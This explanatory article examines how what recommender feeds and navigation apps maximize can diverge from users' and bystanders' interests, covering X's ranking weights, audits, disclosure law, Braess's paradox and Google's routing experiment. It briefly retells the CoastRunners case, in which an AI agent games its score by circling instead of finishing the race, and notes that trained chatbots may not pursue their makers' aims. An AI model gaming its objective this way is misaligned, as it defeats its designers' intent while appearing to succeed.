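# What an optimizing system maximizes and what its users want

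## What does it mean for a system's objective to match someone's interests?

An optimizing system is software that searches through possible outputs for the one that maximizes or minimizes some number. A navigation app looks for the route with the fewest predicted minutes. A video site puts first the clips that a model predicts a viewer will watch longest. Companies train chatbots to give answers that human raters score more highly. The number that a system's makers build or train it to maximize or minimize is its *objective*. The company or public body that runs the system and sets the objective is its *operator*.

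Whether the number stands for anything users care about is a separate question. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit body of about a hundred companies, universities, media and civil-society organisations, asked AI designers "What Are You Optimizing For?" in a project of that name. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* (Stray, 2020) describes the project's aims as documenting the metrics designers and operators use, and eventually making human-centred metrics a standard part of AI practice.

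### One choice between two clips

Suppose a video app can recommend one of two clips to a viewer named Ana, and its predictions about her are perfect. She would watch a compilation of celebrity quarrels for nine minutes and regret it afterwards, or watch a lesson on mending a bicycle for four minutes and value it.

If the objective is watch time, the app shows the quarrels, because it predicts that Ana will watch them for nine minutes and the bicycle lesson for four. If the objective is Ana's rating in a later survey, the app shows the bicycle lesson, because she would give it five stars out of five and the quarrels two. Ana, the clips and the accuracy of the predictions are the same in both cases, so better predictions would not lead the app that maximizes watch time to choose the bicycle lesson. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) makes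 the same point about social media. A system that perfectly predicts engagement (recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and time spent) and then maximizes it has succeeded at its task, and more accurate predictions may only widen the gap between that task and the users' welfare.

YouTube has faced this choice in practice. In 2012 it added watch time to its recommender system, the software that selects and orders videos for each user, because it had learned that people who clicked on a video often did not watch it. But watch time also counts late-night viewing that people regret. In a 2021 post YouTube described a further measure, "valued watchtime", which counts only the time people spend on videos that they rate at four or five stars. This measure would count Ana's four minutes of bicycle repair but not her nine minutes of quarrels. Viewers do not rate every video, so YouTube trains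 a model on the ratings it receives to predict the missing ones, and keeps some real ratings out of the training to check the predictions. In 2025 Search Engine Journal quoted YouTube's Beaupré as saying that the company still uses clicks and watch time, and adds surveys to learn how viewers feel.

Watch time and star ratings are both *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for something that matters but is hard to measure. The rating does better in Ana's case only because the example specifies what she regrets. But in real surveys, the wording of a question can shift the answers, and people tend to answer in ways that others would approve of, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. They conclude that most metrics are proxies for what people care about. A proxy that tracks its target well can also stop doing so once a system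 starts to maximize it.

### Four things that people call "the objective"

Ask four people at the video company what the app optimizes, and they may give four different answers, all of them true.

| Term | What it is | In the invented video app |
|---|---|---|
| Business goal | What the operator wants for itself | More advertising revenue this year |
| Launch metric | The figure that must improve in a test before a change goes live | Minutes watched per user over two weeks |
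| Training target | The quantity that a model learns to predict | Minutes that this viewer will spend on this clip |
| Decision rule | The formula that turns predictions into a choice | Show the clip with the most predicted minutes |

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why engineers don't program business goals directly into the software. Revenue and loyalty are of little use for picking one post for one person, because nobody has a good way to trace such a small decision to its long-term effect. Engagement gives feedback on every post, so engineers use it as a proxy for the larger goals, reasoning that an engaged user is more likely to return and to bring in advertising money.

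People use the launch metric to decide which changes to keep. Operators usually try out a change in an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users one of two versions and compares the results. A team that keeps every change that raises minutes per user and discards the rest is maximizing minutes, even if minutes appear nowhere in its code. The choice of metric can determine whether a change is kept. When YouTube brought watch time into its recommendations, views immediately fell by 20%. The company kept the change because it believed that viewers got more value, but a team with views as its launch metric would have discarded it.

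The training target and the decision rule are easy to run together, and the difference matters. A model trained to predict minutes minimizes its own *error*; it is no better off, by that standard, if people watch for longer. The push towards longer viewing comes from the rule that selects the clip with the highest prediction. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, a report by academics and industry veterans for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, call such a formula a value model. In its simplest form it multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. The video app could use

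score = predicted minutes + *w* × predicted stars

where *w* is a number that the company picks. The quarrels then score 9 + 2*w* and the bicycle lesson 4 + 5*w*. With *w* at 1 the quarrels win by 11 to 9. With *w* at 2 the bicycle lesson wins by 14 to 13, and the switch comes at *w* = 5/3. No model has been retrained. Somebody at the company has merely decided how many minutes of viewing a star is worth.

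(Chatbots complicate this picture. There the training itself does much of the maximizing, and the finished model may not pursue what its makers trained it for.)

Experiments show that the four can differ in practice. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025) describes a twelve-day test in an online shop, with about 1.8 million displays of the recommendation block in each group. The shop compared three models, each trained for a different step from click to purchase, with a plain ordering by product similarity. The model trained to raise the click rate failed to raise it. The model trained on orders lost a small but statistically significant share of clicks but did best on the shop's business aims. The test covered only one shop and was too short to show whether customers came back.

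In *Deep learning for recommender systems*, Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues (2021) report a similar gap at Netflix. Even very large improvements on historical data did not always carry over to A/B tests with real members. According to Netflix (2024), one reason is that a new model can score higher on engineers' proxy for long-term satisfaction while reducing satisfaction itself.

An operator can therefore truthfully say that its goal is happy customers while its ranking formula counts minutes. The software maximizes the score in the decision rule, and the business goal and launch metric help explain how that score was chosen. An operator that wants to change the system's behavior may have to change more than one of these. According to Stray, Facebook did so in 2018, when it changed both the metric it gave its News Feed team and the function that ranked posts.

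### Behaviour, preference and interests

"What people want" is no clearer than "the objective". Ana's nine minutes with the quarrels are *behaviour*, a record of what she did. A *preference* is what she wants. Analysts commonly either infer a revealed preference from what she did, which favours the quarrels, or ask her for a stated preference, which favours the bicycle lesson. Her *interests* are what makes her life go better by her own considered judgement, and they may differ from what she chooses in the moment. Perhaps, thinking it over, she would rather have gone to bed. Neither objective in the example could reveal this, because the app only chooses between clips.

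The usual methods for evaluating recommender systems ignore these differences. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) observes that the dominant measures, such as the share of recommendations that people click on, treat behaviour as the ground truth about satisfaction. There are decent reasons for this: behavioural records outnumber survey answers by many orders of magnitude, and they often do reflect satisfaction. YouTube, for example, found that people are on average more satisfied with the videos they like or share.

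A person's behaviour does not fully reveal their interests, as the philosopher Iason Gabriel explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He separates six things that an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences (what the person would want if rational and well informed), interests, and values. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they give the future too little weight. They also adapt to hardship. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has known little but misfortune may be more easily reconciled to deprivation, and so ask for less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024)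 argues that even preferences themselves, as distinct from behaviour, can serve as proxies for values but should not be the target, because people construct them out of their values, norms and reasons.

People disagree about how far to go beyond preferences. Gabriel uses "interests" for what is objectively best for a person, including health, education and social relationships. The definition by considered judgement is more modest and closer to what Moehring and colleagues call long-term user value, meaning outcomes that fit a person's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". It leaves the final judgement to Ana, which is better than having a video company decide what is good for her. But it also brings back Sen's problem, because someone who has learned to expect little may still ask for little after careful reflection.

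Logs also don't record people's considered judgement, so anyone who wants to check an objective against their interests needs another measurement, such as a survey or a later report of regret, which is itself a proxy.

### Match with whom?

Whether a system's objective matches someone's interests depends on whose interests are meant, so each party's should be considered separately. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov et al., 2021) names three parties for a recommender system: its designers, its users, and society as a whole.

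One way to assess a system's objective is to compare it with what its designers meant by it. Gabriel retells a well-known failure in which researchers trained an AI agent to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race and used the score as a proxy for that, but the agent went in circles, collecting a high score without ever finishing. YouTube had a similar problem when it relied on clicks in its early years. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights would click on one promising title after another and find people in their bedrooms talking about the match.

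A system's objective can match what its designers intended without matching what its users want, or the reverse. If the designers of Ana's app wanted only to keep people watching for a long time, the app does exactly what they intended but still serves her badly.

The remaining comparison is with the interests of *stakeholders*, meaning all the people a system affects, whether or not they use it. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues point out that driving directions can send a stream of cars through a quiet neighbourhood. The directions may please the driver and work as the designers intended, but residents who don't use the app still have to live with the traffic. A music service's stakeholders include musicians, who need listeners to find them. Stray gives the example of scheduling software that maximizes efficiency for an employer but produces erratic shifts that disrupt workers' lives.

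An operator who knew perfectly what was good for each driver and each resident would still not know how many minutes of a driver's time should outweigh a resident's peace. Gabriel argues that such trade-offs call for principles of justice or rights, which no amount of data about individual interests can supply.

### Mismatch without ill will

None of these mismatches requires anyone to intend harm. Lerman calls them "functional, not intended", meaning that the system performs as designed but the measured signal diverges from what people value. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of online advertisements that feature earwax or toenail fungus. They probably appear because hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so the software records a success if even one person in a thousand clicks on a revolting picture out of morbid curiosity. It does not count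 the people who recoil and leave the page.

Incentives inside companies have the same effect. According to Moehring and colleagues, operators reward product teams for short-term gains in usage because advertisers pay for attention this week and this quarter. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson (2025) also attributes the design of feeds to their business models, and adds that the safest choices are sometimes not the most profitable.

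Sometimes a company's interests do match its users' interests. Netflix depends on monthly subscriptions, and Steck and colleagues explain that satisfied members are more likely to stay, which directly affects revenue. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that companies in general are paying more attention to long-term satisfaction, because a large and loyal user base promises more income later. Even a company that measures watch time can gain from promoting some popular content less. YouTube reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months after it demoted salacious, tabloid-style videos, though YouTube also has the most to gain from that figure. "Long-term satisfaction" in this literature often means retention, which is also a measure of behaviour. Moehring and colleagues class long-term retention among the clearer signals of what users want, but people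 also keep paying for things out of habit.

A company's business model is weak evidence about whether its objective matches its users' interests. Users' own impressions are not much better. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites research by Dokoupil and Peska in which people's beliefs about what a recommender system was optimizing differed substantially from what it optimized.

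## How can an outsider find out what a system is maximizing?

Users often guess wrong about what a system maximizes, so outsiders need better evidence than impressions. There are five main sources, listed roughly from strongest to weakest as evidence about the decision rule: published code, operators' own descriptions, disclosures required by law, court documents and leaks, and audits, in which researchers infer how a system behaves from its outputs. For business goals and launch metrics, a leaked memo can be better evidence than the code. Outsiders rarely get to see the code, because social media companies usually guard it closely, as the AFP report *Amusing or addictive?* (eNCA, 2026) notes.

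### The weighted score

Many feeds put first the posts that score highest on a longer version of the video app's formula. The predictions in it are the probabilities that this particular user will like a post, reply to it, share it and so on:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

Suppose a feed has two posts to order and considers only likes and replies.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with replies weighted 10 |
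|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

Post A comes first with equal weights, but post B comes first by a wide margin when replies are weighted 10. The order flips when a reply is worth one and a half likes. As with the video app, only the weights have changed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) calls setting them "a judgment made by the platform". An outsider who knows only that a feed "takes likes and replies into account" can't tell which post it would show first. They also need the weights, or at least the ratios between them, since doubling every weight doesn't change the order.

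### Published code: the case of X

The best-documented feed is the "For You" timeline of X, which was called Twitter until July 2023. On 31 March 2023 the company published a large part of its recommendation code. The most informative part was a readme file (a note that accompanies code), where a former Facebook data scientist found the weights used to rank posts. A predicted like counted 0.5, a predicted repost 1 and a predicted reply 13.5. Social Media Today lists others: 10 for opening a conversation and staying at least two minutes, 12 for visiting the author's profile and liking or replying to a post there, and 75 for a reply that the author then engages with. A predicted reply therefore counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted reply that the author engages with counted 150 times as much as a predicted like.

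These numbers are out of date, but we can still learn from how people read them. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, a collection of reactions on the blog mjtsai, includes a reader who drew the opposite conclusion from the same release, that likes get a 30-fold boost, retweets 20 and replies only 1. A big codebase contains many numbers, and the live feed may not use one just because it looks like a ranking weight.

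The release also had large gaps, and one critic quoted by Fortune (2023) called it "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". An analysis by CSMaP, New York University's centre for research on social media and politics, found that key parameters, feature sets and the trained models' weights were missing or abstracted. These weights are the millions of numbers inside a model that produce its predictions, and are separate from the handful of numbers in the scoring formula.

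X added about 65,000 lines in 2025, largely to bring its language model Grok into moderation, annotation and ranking. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, worked through the result, some 615,000 lines in all. They started from the timeline that a user sees and followed each decision back through the code to whatever produced it. They first checked that the live pipeline could reach each component, and so set aside 36 references to parameters left over from 2023 that the newer system no longer used. They then graded the rest by how much a reader could see:

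- the logic and its numbers
- the logic, with the numbers set somewhere else
- only a call to some outside service or model
- only a name.

The components that filter out posts and rank the rest fell into the bottom two grades. In 13 places, tracing the system led to a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. For instance, a reader could see that Grok labeled posts, but not how it chose the labels.

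In January 2026 X published a new system built around a single model, Phoenix, which predicts what a user will do from what they did before. Musk promised updates every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). In its description of the code, X (2026) gave the scoring rule in the form above, listed fifteen predicted actions from likes to reports, and announced that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning the signals engineers had written by hand. The code is now shorter and easier to follow, but a reader can learn less from it because more of the system's behaviour comes from patterns the model has learned. The January release also left out the formula's numerical weights, which someone would need to choose between post A and post B.

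The numbers were released on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the release, lists fifteen of them. In this table, the 2023 figure for reports comes from the newsletter helloai.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

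Copying a post's link got a weight of 20, the highest among the ordinary positive actions. Muting the author got −58.8, pressing "not interested" got −43.2, and blocking got −31.2.

People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly announced that one report cancels out 468 likes, and X added a comment to the code the next day to explain the error. The weights multiply the probability that *this viewer* will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports it has received. On average, the probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. If a viewer has a 0.10 chance of liking a post and a 0.0001 chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.05 to the score and the possible report subtracts 0.0234, less than half as much.

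Outsiders may misjudge a company's values if they look only at its weights. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, X sets the weights partly to make up for how rarely people take some actions. The weight of 20 for copying a link may mean that X values copied links, that hardly anyone copies them, or both. To tell how much an action affects the feed, an outsider needs to know its typical probability as well as its weight.

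The table of weights doesn't fully show how X ranks posts either. According to the same walkthrough, after computing the weighted sum, X multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, lowers the scores of successive posts by one author, and reorders the top posts for variety. The reply weight also rises from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other.

Weights also go out of date quickly. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December 2026, X had changed the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72 and the weight for a like from 0.5 to 0.708. The "not interested" penalty grew relative to the penalty for a report, which stayed at −234, but shrank relative to a like, from 86.4 likes to 78.7. Mick also found new code that stops counting predicted replies for posts that fish for them, but the last switch needed to turn it on is not public, so nobody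 outside X can confirm that it is live.

The August version came with training code and synthetic data for experiments, but it left out the records of user behaviour from which the production model learns, which is a serious gap. A 2023 analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that data matter much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. The releases also leave out the launch metrics, so anyone can now see that X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5, but not which test result persuaded it to do so.

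Outsiders also cannot confirm that the code X publishes is the code it runs. Bekavac and Mayer point out that this is a general limit of such releases, and readers raised the same doubt in the comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite third parties to check the running system against the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would make the releases more useful than another hundred thousand lines of code would.

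Despite these gaps, code lets researchers change one part of the system and see what follows, which no other source allows. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker as a simulation, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election, and tried out different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sites, and sometimes increased it. The advantage did shrink when a post needed a minimum of predicted replies and quotes before likes and reposts could lift it fully. In a plain sum, enough predicted likes can always make up for missing replies, whatever the weights are. The form of the rule therefore reflects a judgement too, though a simulation can't establish how real users would respond to a different one.

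### What operators say, and what the law makes them say

Companies' own accounts can give reasons for their decisions that can't be found in the code. No one could have worked out from YouTube's software why the company kept optimizing for watch time when views fell. But companies choose what to disclose, seldom give numbers, and benefit if readers believe them. Bekavac and Mayer sensibly used X's help pages and executives' posts to decide which parts of the code to inspect, but did not base any claims about the code on them.

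Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. This gives users a statement that a regulator can hold the company to, but the article doesn't require platforms to disclose the weights. A platform could write "we consider how likely you are to like or reply to a post, and we give replies more importance because they show deeper interest". That would be true whether replies were weighted at 1.2, which puts post A first, or at 10, which puts post B first.

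Other articles of the Act require more of the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling (Article 38), which researchers can compare with the ordinary feed. Regulators can demand an explanation of a system's design and logic, and vetted researchers can apply for non-public data needed to study systemic risks (Article 40). The Act doesn't explicitly mention source code, though Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in Article 40 that excludes it. But a researcher who obtained the code could still run into the same 13 dead ends if the platform handed over no more than X had published.

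### Court documents and leaks

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over emails, test results and internal presentations, and employees sometimes leak them. These documents are the most likely place for an outsider to learn what a team had to improve to launch a change, or what managers knew about the side effects. The 2026 Los Angeles trial, in which technology companies were accused of building "addiction machines", was partly about design, and no one can tell from a ranking formula alone what its designers were trying to do.

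Leaks can also expose the formula. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites a December 2021 report on TikTok's ranking, which relied on predictions of viewing time, likes and comments. TikTok had not published its ranking code, and outsiders could not have learned this much by using the app.

Such documents are genuine in a way that a press release may not be, but they are incomplete. A lawyer or a whistleblower chose them to support a case, an internal proposal may never have been adopted, and the company may have changed a formula several times before the public reads it.

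### Audits

Most research on commercial feeds relies on audits because they require no cooperation from the operator. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, cited by Bekavac and Mayer, found only one that inspected source code directly, and that one did not examine a recommender system. An auditor needs only a way to collect outputs and something to compare them with. Kafai and Ottina found in developing classroom audits that even high school students can do this.

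Researchers can collect a system's outputs with *test accounts*, also known as sock puppets. Software operates each account according to a script, such as watching every football video to the end and skipping the rest, and records what the system recommends. To isolate the effect of one factor, researchers can compare two accounts that differ only in that factor. But a script doesn't reproduce the boredom, friendships and bad days that affect how people use a system, so a feed that adapts to a script may look little like anyone's real feed.

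*Donated data* consists of viewing histories or copies of feeds that real people hand over. This solves the problem of realism, but people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. A donated history also usually leaves out the candidate posts that the system didn't show.

*Browser extensions* collect the feed as it arrives. Milli and colleagues used one in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. It recorded the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, covering the page so that they wouldn't see the posts early. At the same moment, the researchers requested the ten newest posts from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets in random order. The method only reaches people who use the platform in a browser and agree to install the software, and it misses the phone app. This study also depended on Twitter's data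 interface for the second set of posts, and the company almost completely closed that interface to researchers the same year.

Those newest posts form a *chronological feed*, the most common baseline in audits of social media. Comparing a ranked feed with it holds constant whom a person follows. If the ranked feed is angrier, as Milli and colleagues found, the explanation can't simply be that the user follows angry people. But perhaps the user prefers the angrier posts from those accounts and would have picked them by hand. For that reason, the researchers call a difference from the chronological feed on its own "far from conclusive", and they also asked people which posts they wanted. When only the ranked feed includes posts from strangers, the two feeds also differ in which posts are available to show, as well as in how they are ranked.

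The algorithm may also influence the chronological feed that auditors treat as the neutral case. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, reported in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), turning on the "For You" feed shifted political opinions, and the shift persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. If people also follow accounts that the algorithm introduced to them, it will still affect what they see in the chronological feed.

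A deeper difficulty is that many objectives produce the same outputs. Suppose an auditor knew the feed's predictions for posts A and B, which is unlikely, and saw B appear first. If the feed ranks posts by likes and replies, a reply must weigh more than 1.5 times as much as a like, but it could weigh 2 or 200 times as much. The feed might instead ignore replies and rank posts by how people rate them in surveys, if B happens to do better there. Audits are therefore better at ruling objectives out than at identifying a single one. If posts like B keep coming first, for example, an operator that claims to weight likes and replies equally would need to explain why.

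It helps to combine evidence from a system's outputs with its formula, where that is published. 404 Media (2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's feed put engagement above all else. On most platforms that would remain an inference from outputs, but X has published its formula, so anyone can see that it is a weighted sum of predicted clicks, replies and shares.

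### Questions to put to any system

An outsider can ask these of a route planner or a search engine as well as a feed:

1. Which quantities go into the score, and how much of one makes up for a loss of another?
2. What happens after the scoring, such as filters, boosts and advertisements?
3. Which figure has to improve before the operator keeps a change?
4. Whose behaviour did the system learn from, and what did nobody record?
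5. Who supplied these answers, on what date, and has anyone independent checked them against the running system?
6. What could the system show that would prove the operator's account wrong?

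## Whose time does a navigation app save?

Drivers want to arrive sooner and rarely regret it, so a route planner that minimizes travel time should serve them well. But its routes also affect other people on the road and those who live beside it.

### How an app computes a route

The app represents the road network as a *graph*, a set of junctions connected by roads, and gives each stretch of road a predicted travel time. According to Wang (2026), in *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*, Google Maps bases its predictions on live data about its users and on historical records, including governments' data. Phones moving along a road show how fast traffic is moving, so the predictions depend on many people using the app. They also reflect how people drive, even when they drive illegally. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*,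 a volunteer who edits the map of Waze, another Google-owned app, describes driving at 130 km/h on a motorway and seeing the predicted arrival time get later. Waze evidently used an average speed above the legal limit.

Navigation apps build on an algorithm that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959 to find the quickest route. It records the shortest travel time found so far from the start to each junction. It repeatedly picks the unvisited junction with the shortest time and checks whether continuing from there reaches any neighbouring junction sooner.

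Suppose a driver wants to get from home to a hospital. The road from home to the bridge takes 4 minutes, and the road from home to the market takes 1. From the market, one road reaches the bridge in 2 minutes and another reaches the hospital in 7. The road from the bridge to the hospital takes 3 minutes.

| Step | Best time to market | Best time to bridge | Best time to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
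| Start from home | 1 | 4 | none yet |
| Go on from the market | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Go on from the bridge | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The quickest route takes 6 minutes and goes through the market, then the bridge. Once the algorithm finds a 3-minute way to the bridge, it discards the 4-minute one. This is safe when travel times are fixed, because the first part of a quickest route is itself a quickest route. If there were a faster way to the bridge, the driver could take it and reach the hospital sooner.

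The argument can fail when travel times change during the trip. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025), a case study for computer science teachers, gives an example. A driver leaves *s* at time 0 and has to pass through *v* to reach *f*. The direct road gets to *v* at time 1, and a detour through *u* gets there at time 2. The last road, from *v* to *f*, takes 10 units of time for anyone who enters it before time 2, and 1 unit from then on. So a driver who takes the direct road to *v* and continues without waiting arrives at time 11, while a driver who takes the detour arrives at time 3. Dijkstra's method would keep the time of 1 for *v*, discard the detour and return the route that arrives at 11.

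The example works only because a later car overtakes an earlier one on the last road. Bellenguez and colleagues prove that the simple method is valid again if this never happens. If *c*(*t*) is the time a road takes for a car that enters it at time *t*, the condition is that whenever *t*₁ < *t*₂,

*t*₁ + *c*(*t*₁) < *t*₂ + *c*(*t*₂)

If a car that enters a road earlier always reaches the end of it earlier, the algorithm can safely discard the slower ways of reaching each junction. It only needs to look up each road's travel time for the moment when the car would get there. This condition is realistic for most traffic, since setting off later rarely gets anyone there sooner. Without it, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large network.

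The calculation includes other people's driving only as a forecast and has no term for the delay that the driver's own car will cause them.

### When everyone takes the quickest route

The missing term can make every driver worse off. The mathematician Dietrich Braess published the best-known example in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers want to get from one town to another by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes (number of cars ÷ 100) minutes, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The drivers split evenly, and everyone's trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

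Now the authorities open a link between the midpoints of the two routes, so short that it takes no time to cross. A driver can now use both narrow roads and neither wide one. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes on a wide road, so each driver does better on the narrow roads whatever the others do. They all take the link, and each trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem* shows that a single driver who returned to one of the old routes would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

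An app that minimizes each user's travel time would recommend the link to all 4,000 drivers, and each recommendation would be correct. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) point out in *The Braess Paradox* that the paradox arises only when drivers choose independently.

The economist Arthur Pigou had described a simpler case in 1920. A wide road always takes one hour, and a narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everybody takes it, *x* is 1, and the average time is one hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 hours. Nobody would travel for longer than before, and half the drivers would save half an hour. But this arrangement wouldn't last, because anyone on the wide road could save nearly half an hour by switching.

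*Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (Paul, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines traffic theorists' terms for these outcomes. In a *user equilibrium*, or Wardrop equilibrium, every route in use between two places is at least as quick as any alternative, so no driver gains by switching. A *social optimum* is a distribution of traffic that minimizes drivers' total travel time, which is the sum over all roads of *f* × ℓ(*f*), where *f* is the number of cars on a road and ℓ(*f*) is the time each takes to travel it. The *price of anarchy* is the total time at the equilibrium divided by the total time at the optimum. For Pigou's roads, it is 1/0.75, or 4/3.

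The price of anarchy is the total travel time when drivers each take their own quickest route, divided by the lowest total possible. On any network, it is at most 4/3 if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, and at most about 2.15 with the steeper curves that engineers commonly use. The price of anarchy on real networks seems to be well below these limits. On the eight that Paul and colleagues tested, it was between 1.014 and 1.094 at ordinary demand, and at most 1.20 when they changed the demand. At ordinary demand, drivers therefore spend perhaps 1 to 9% more time on the road than they need to.

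*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites a study that found a cut of up to 30% in the time lost in congestion, which is only part of the total trip time. If congestion adds 5 minutes to a half-hour drive, removing 30% of the delay saves a minute and a half, or 5% of the trip. Individual savings in the study were between one and three minutes.

### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

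When one more car joins a road, it slows each of the *f* cars already there by ℓ′(*f*), the rate at which travel time rises with each extra car, so the total delay to them is *f* × ℓ′(*f*). Drivers ignore this delay when they choose a route, but they take it into account if they have to pay a toll equal to it, calculated for the traffic at the social optimum. On Pigou's narrow road, *x* is 0.5 at the optimum and ℓ′ is 1, so the toll should be worth half an hour. A driver on the narrow road then spends half an hour travelling and pays a toll worth another half hour. The total equals the hour spent on the wide road, so nobody has a reason to switch.

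This does not by itself make drivers better off. Each driver's travel time and toll together are still equivalent to one hour. The whole saving, worth a quarter of an hour per driver, goes to the authority as toll revenue, and whether drivers benefit depends on how the authority uses it.

An app could get the same result without money by adding *f* × ℓ′(*f*) to each road's travel time in its own calculation. It would then minimize drivers' total travel time. In the Braess network with the link open, it would send 500 drivers across the link, a trip of 45 minutes, and the other 3,500 along the old routes, a trip of 67.5 minutes. The average is 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the link opened and far less than 80. But the app would be sending seven in eight drivers on a route 22.5 minutes slower than one they could see on the map.

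This is one reason to doubt that commercial apps work this way. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that they don't, because an app cannot make drivers comply. The extra term is also hard to estimate. According to the Center for Transportation Studies' *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, the main challenge is predicting quickly enough how one driver's choice affects congestion for other drivers.

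### Do apps ease congestion?

Navigation apps steer drivers around closures and queues, and there is decent evidence that this helps other people as well as the driver. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which Google's routing cut average travel time by 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%. Their own simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome gave more mixed results. They requested routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and varied the share of drivers following them from 0% to 100%. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with small random errors to imitate imperfect knowledge.

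In light traffic the apps mostly reduced emissions. In heavy traffic the result depended on the city and on how many drivers used them. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom reduced emissions by 19 to 22% when everyone followed their advice. In Rome the benefit peaked when somewhere between 20 and 70% of drivers followed an app, depending on the app, and then shrank. With everyone on Bing Maps, Rome's emissions were 9.1% higher than with no app. As more drivers follow the same advice, they converge on fewer roads, and in Rome these were already busy main roads.

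Google has since tried a different objective on real drivers. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large US cities. In each city, the company's researchers picked about 100 regularly congested stretches of road and added a penalty to them in Google Maps' route calculation, so that it favored alternatives with similar travel times and road types. They switched the whole city between the old and new versions on alternating days. An ordinary A/B test would have been misleading, because drivers who got the old directions would also have benefited from the emptier roads.

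The new version changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches and by about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic. At the busiest times, the increase across all affected roads was 0.5%. With a 0.35% increase, someone who spends half an hour on these roads saves about six seconds, whether or not they use Google Maps.

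The published summary gives no separate figure for how much time the diverted drivers lost. Smith (2026), in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, a piece for the conservative site RedState, objects that nobody asked the drivers' permission. Even if the detours were short, the complaint is fair, because people who ask for directions assume the app is trying to save *their* time. If the detours fell on different people each day, most drivers might still save time overall, but commuters who have to pass the same bottleneck every morning could lose time every day.

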